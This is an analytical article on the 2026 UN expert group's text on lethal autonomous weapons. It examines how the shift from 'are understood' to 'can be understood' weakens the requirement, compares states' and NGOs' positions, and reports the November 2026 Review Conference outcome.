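In the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects "are understood", by testing the weapon and training its commanders and operators. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair told delegates that he had changed this to "can be understood" because "an understanding is difficult to ensure".

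He used the same phrase after the report's adoption, when he described a requirement that the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". Speech-recognition software is unlikely to have produced the phrase by mistake in both transcripts. But the authoritative source for the exact wording is the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

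The two versions could lead to different results. Suppose an army trains 40 officers to use a weapon, then tests whether they can predict what it will do in realistic situations, and only 12 can. Under the December wording, the army has more work to do, because most of the officers don't understand the weapon. Under the new wording, the army could argue that it has done enough, since the 12 are evidence that people can understand the weapon. It could then put all 40 in command.

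The chair was right that no government can guarantee what an officer will understand during an attack. But armed forces can test people's knowledge beforehand, as they do with pilots. The draft could have asked states to let only people who had passed such a test use the weapon. States could have met that duty, and it would still have required understanding.

The new wording could be more demanding in one respect. If nobody can predict how a weapon will behave in fog, however much training they receive, the weapon fails the requirement. The designer would then have to test it more, simplify it, or make it stop working in fog. An adaptive weapon would also have to remain understandable after it had adapted, because its new behaviour is part of the circumstances in which people use it.

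That reading would be easier to defend if the elements still referred to design and development. They would also need to identify who must be able to understand the weapon. If it is enough for the supplier's engineers to understand it, a state could comply even if no commander could understand the weapon. The US directive's clause on "relevant personnel" has a similar weakness.

### New rules or existing law

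Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement. In its view, even the word "must" in the elements only reflects obligations that each state already has. Those obligations differ between states. Türkiye, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its members to review new weapons.

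Türkiye is right that the elements create no legal duties by themselves. Its reading also fits the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, which refers to what humanitarian law already requires. The ICRC describes that prohibition as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. But the December draft went further by listing measures such as limits on the number of engagements and on learning during a mission. Existing law might lead a careful commander to take those precautions, but it doesn't spell them out. As delegates removed such measures, Türkiye's description of the text became more accurate.

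The ICRC wants binding rules that add to existing law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that use people as their target type, arguing that they would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Those objects remain military, whereas a civilian bus may be a lawful target only while it carries troops, who may have left by the time the weapon strikes.

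These two rules would reduce how much a commander has to understand about a weapon's decisions, because the weapon would never have to determine whether a person was surrendering or what a bus was carrying. Designers would have to leave those target types out of the software. The rules would not prevent every mistake, since a drone could still misidentify a tractor as a tank, or attack a correctly identified tank beside a school. States would still need to limit where and for how long the weapon operates.

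Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants the measures on testing and training to become legal rules as well. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It argued that the December draft required such control but did not make clear that weapons without it are prohibited.

Russia rejects any additional restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States took a less absolute position in September. It praised the elements and proposed several years of detailed work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could show which safeguards work, but armed forces may be unwilling to reveal their error rates.

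### The Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, about 55% of its members, so under a majority rule they could have opened negotiations by themselves. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026.

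The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to their proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which summarises a Reuters report. The members instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status.

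Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports the ICRC's regret that states had missed an opportunity. The ICRC noted that in October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The vote shows wide support, but it cannot override an objection under the convention's consensus rule.

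The new mandate moves the work forward because the group now has to develop the instrument itself. The group could restore the limit on in-mission learning, which France named as a subject for further work, and the review of modified weapons, which the United States named. It could also require states to test whether commanders understand a weapon before using it. But any state that objected to such measures in September can object again, and making the instrument binding would not make up for weak wording. A treaty that only requires that a weapon can be understood could demand less of an army than a voluntary code that requires its officers to pass a test.
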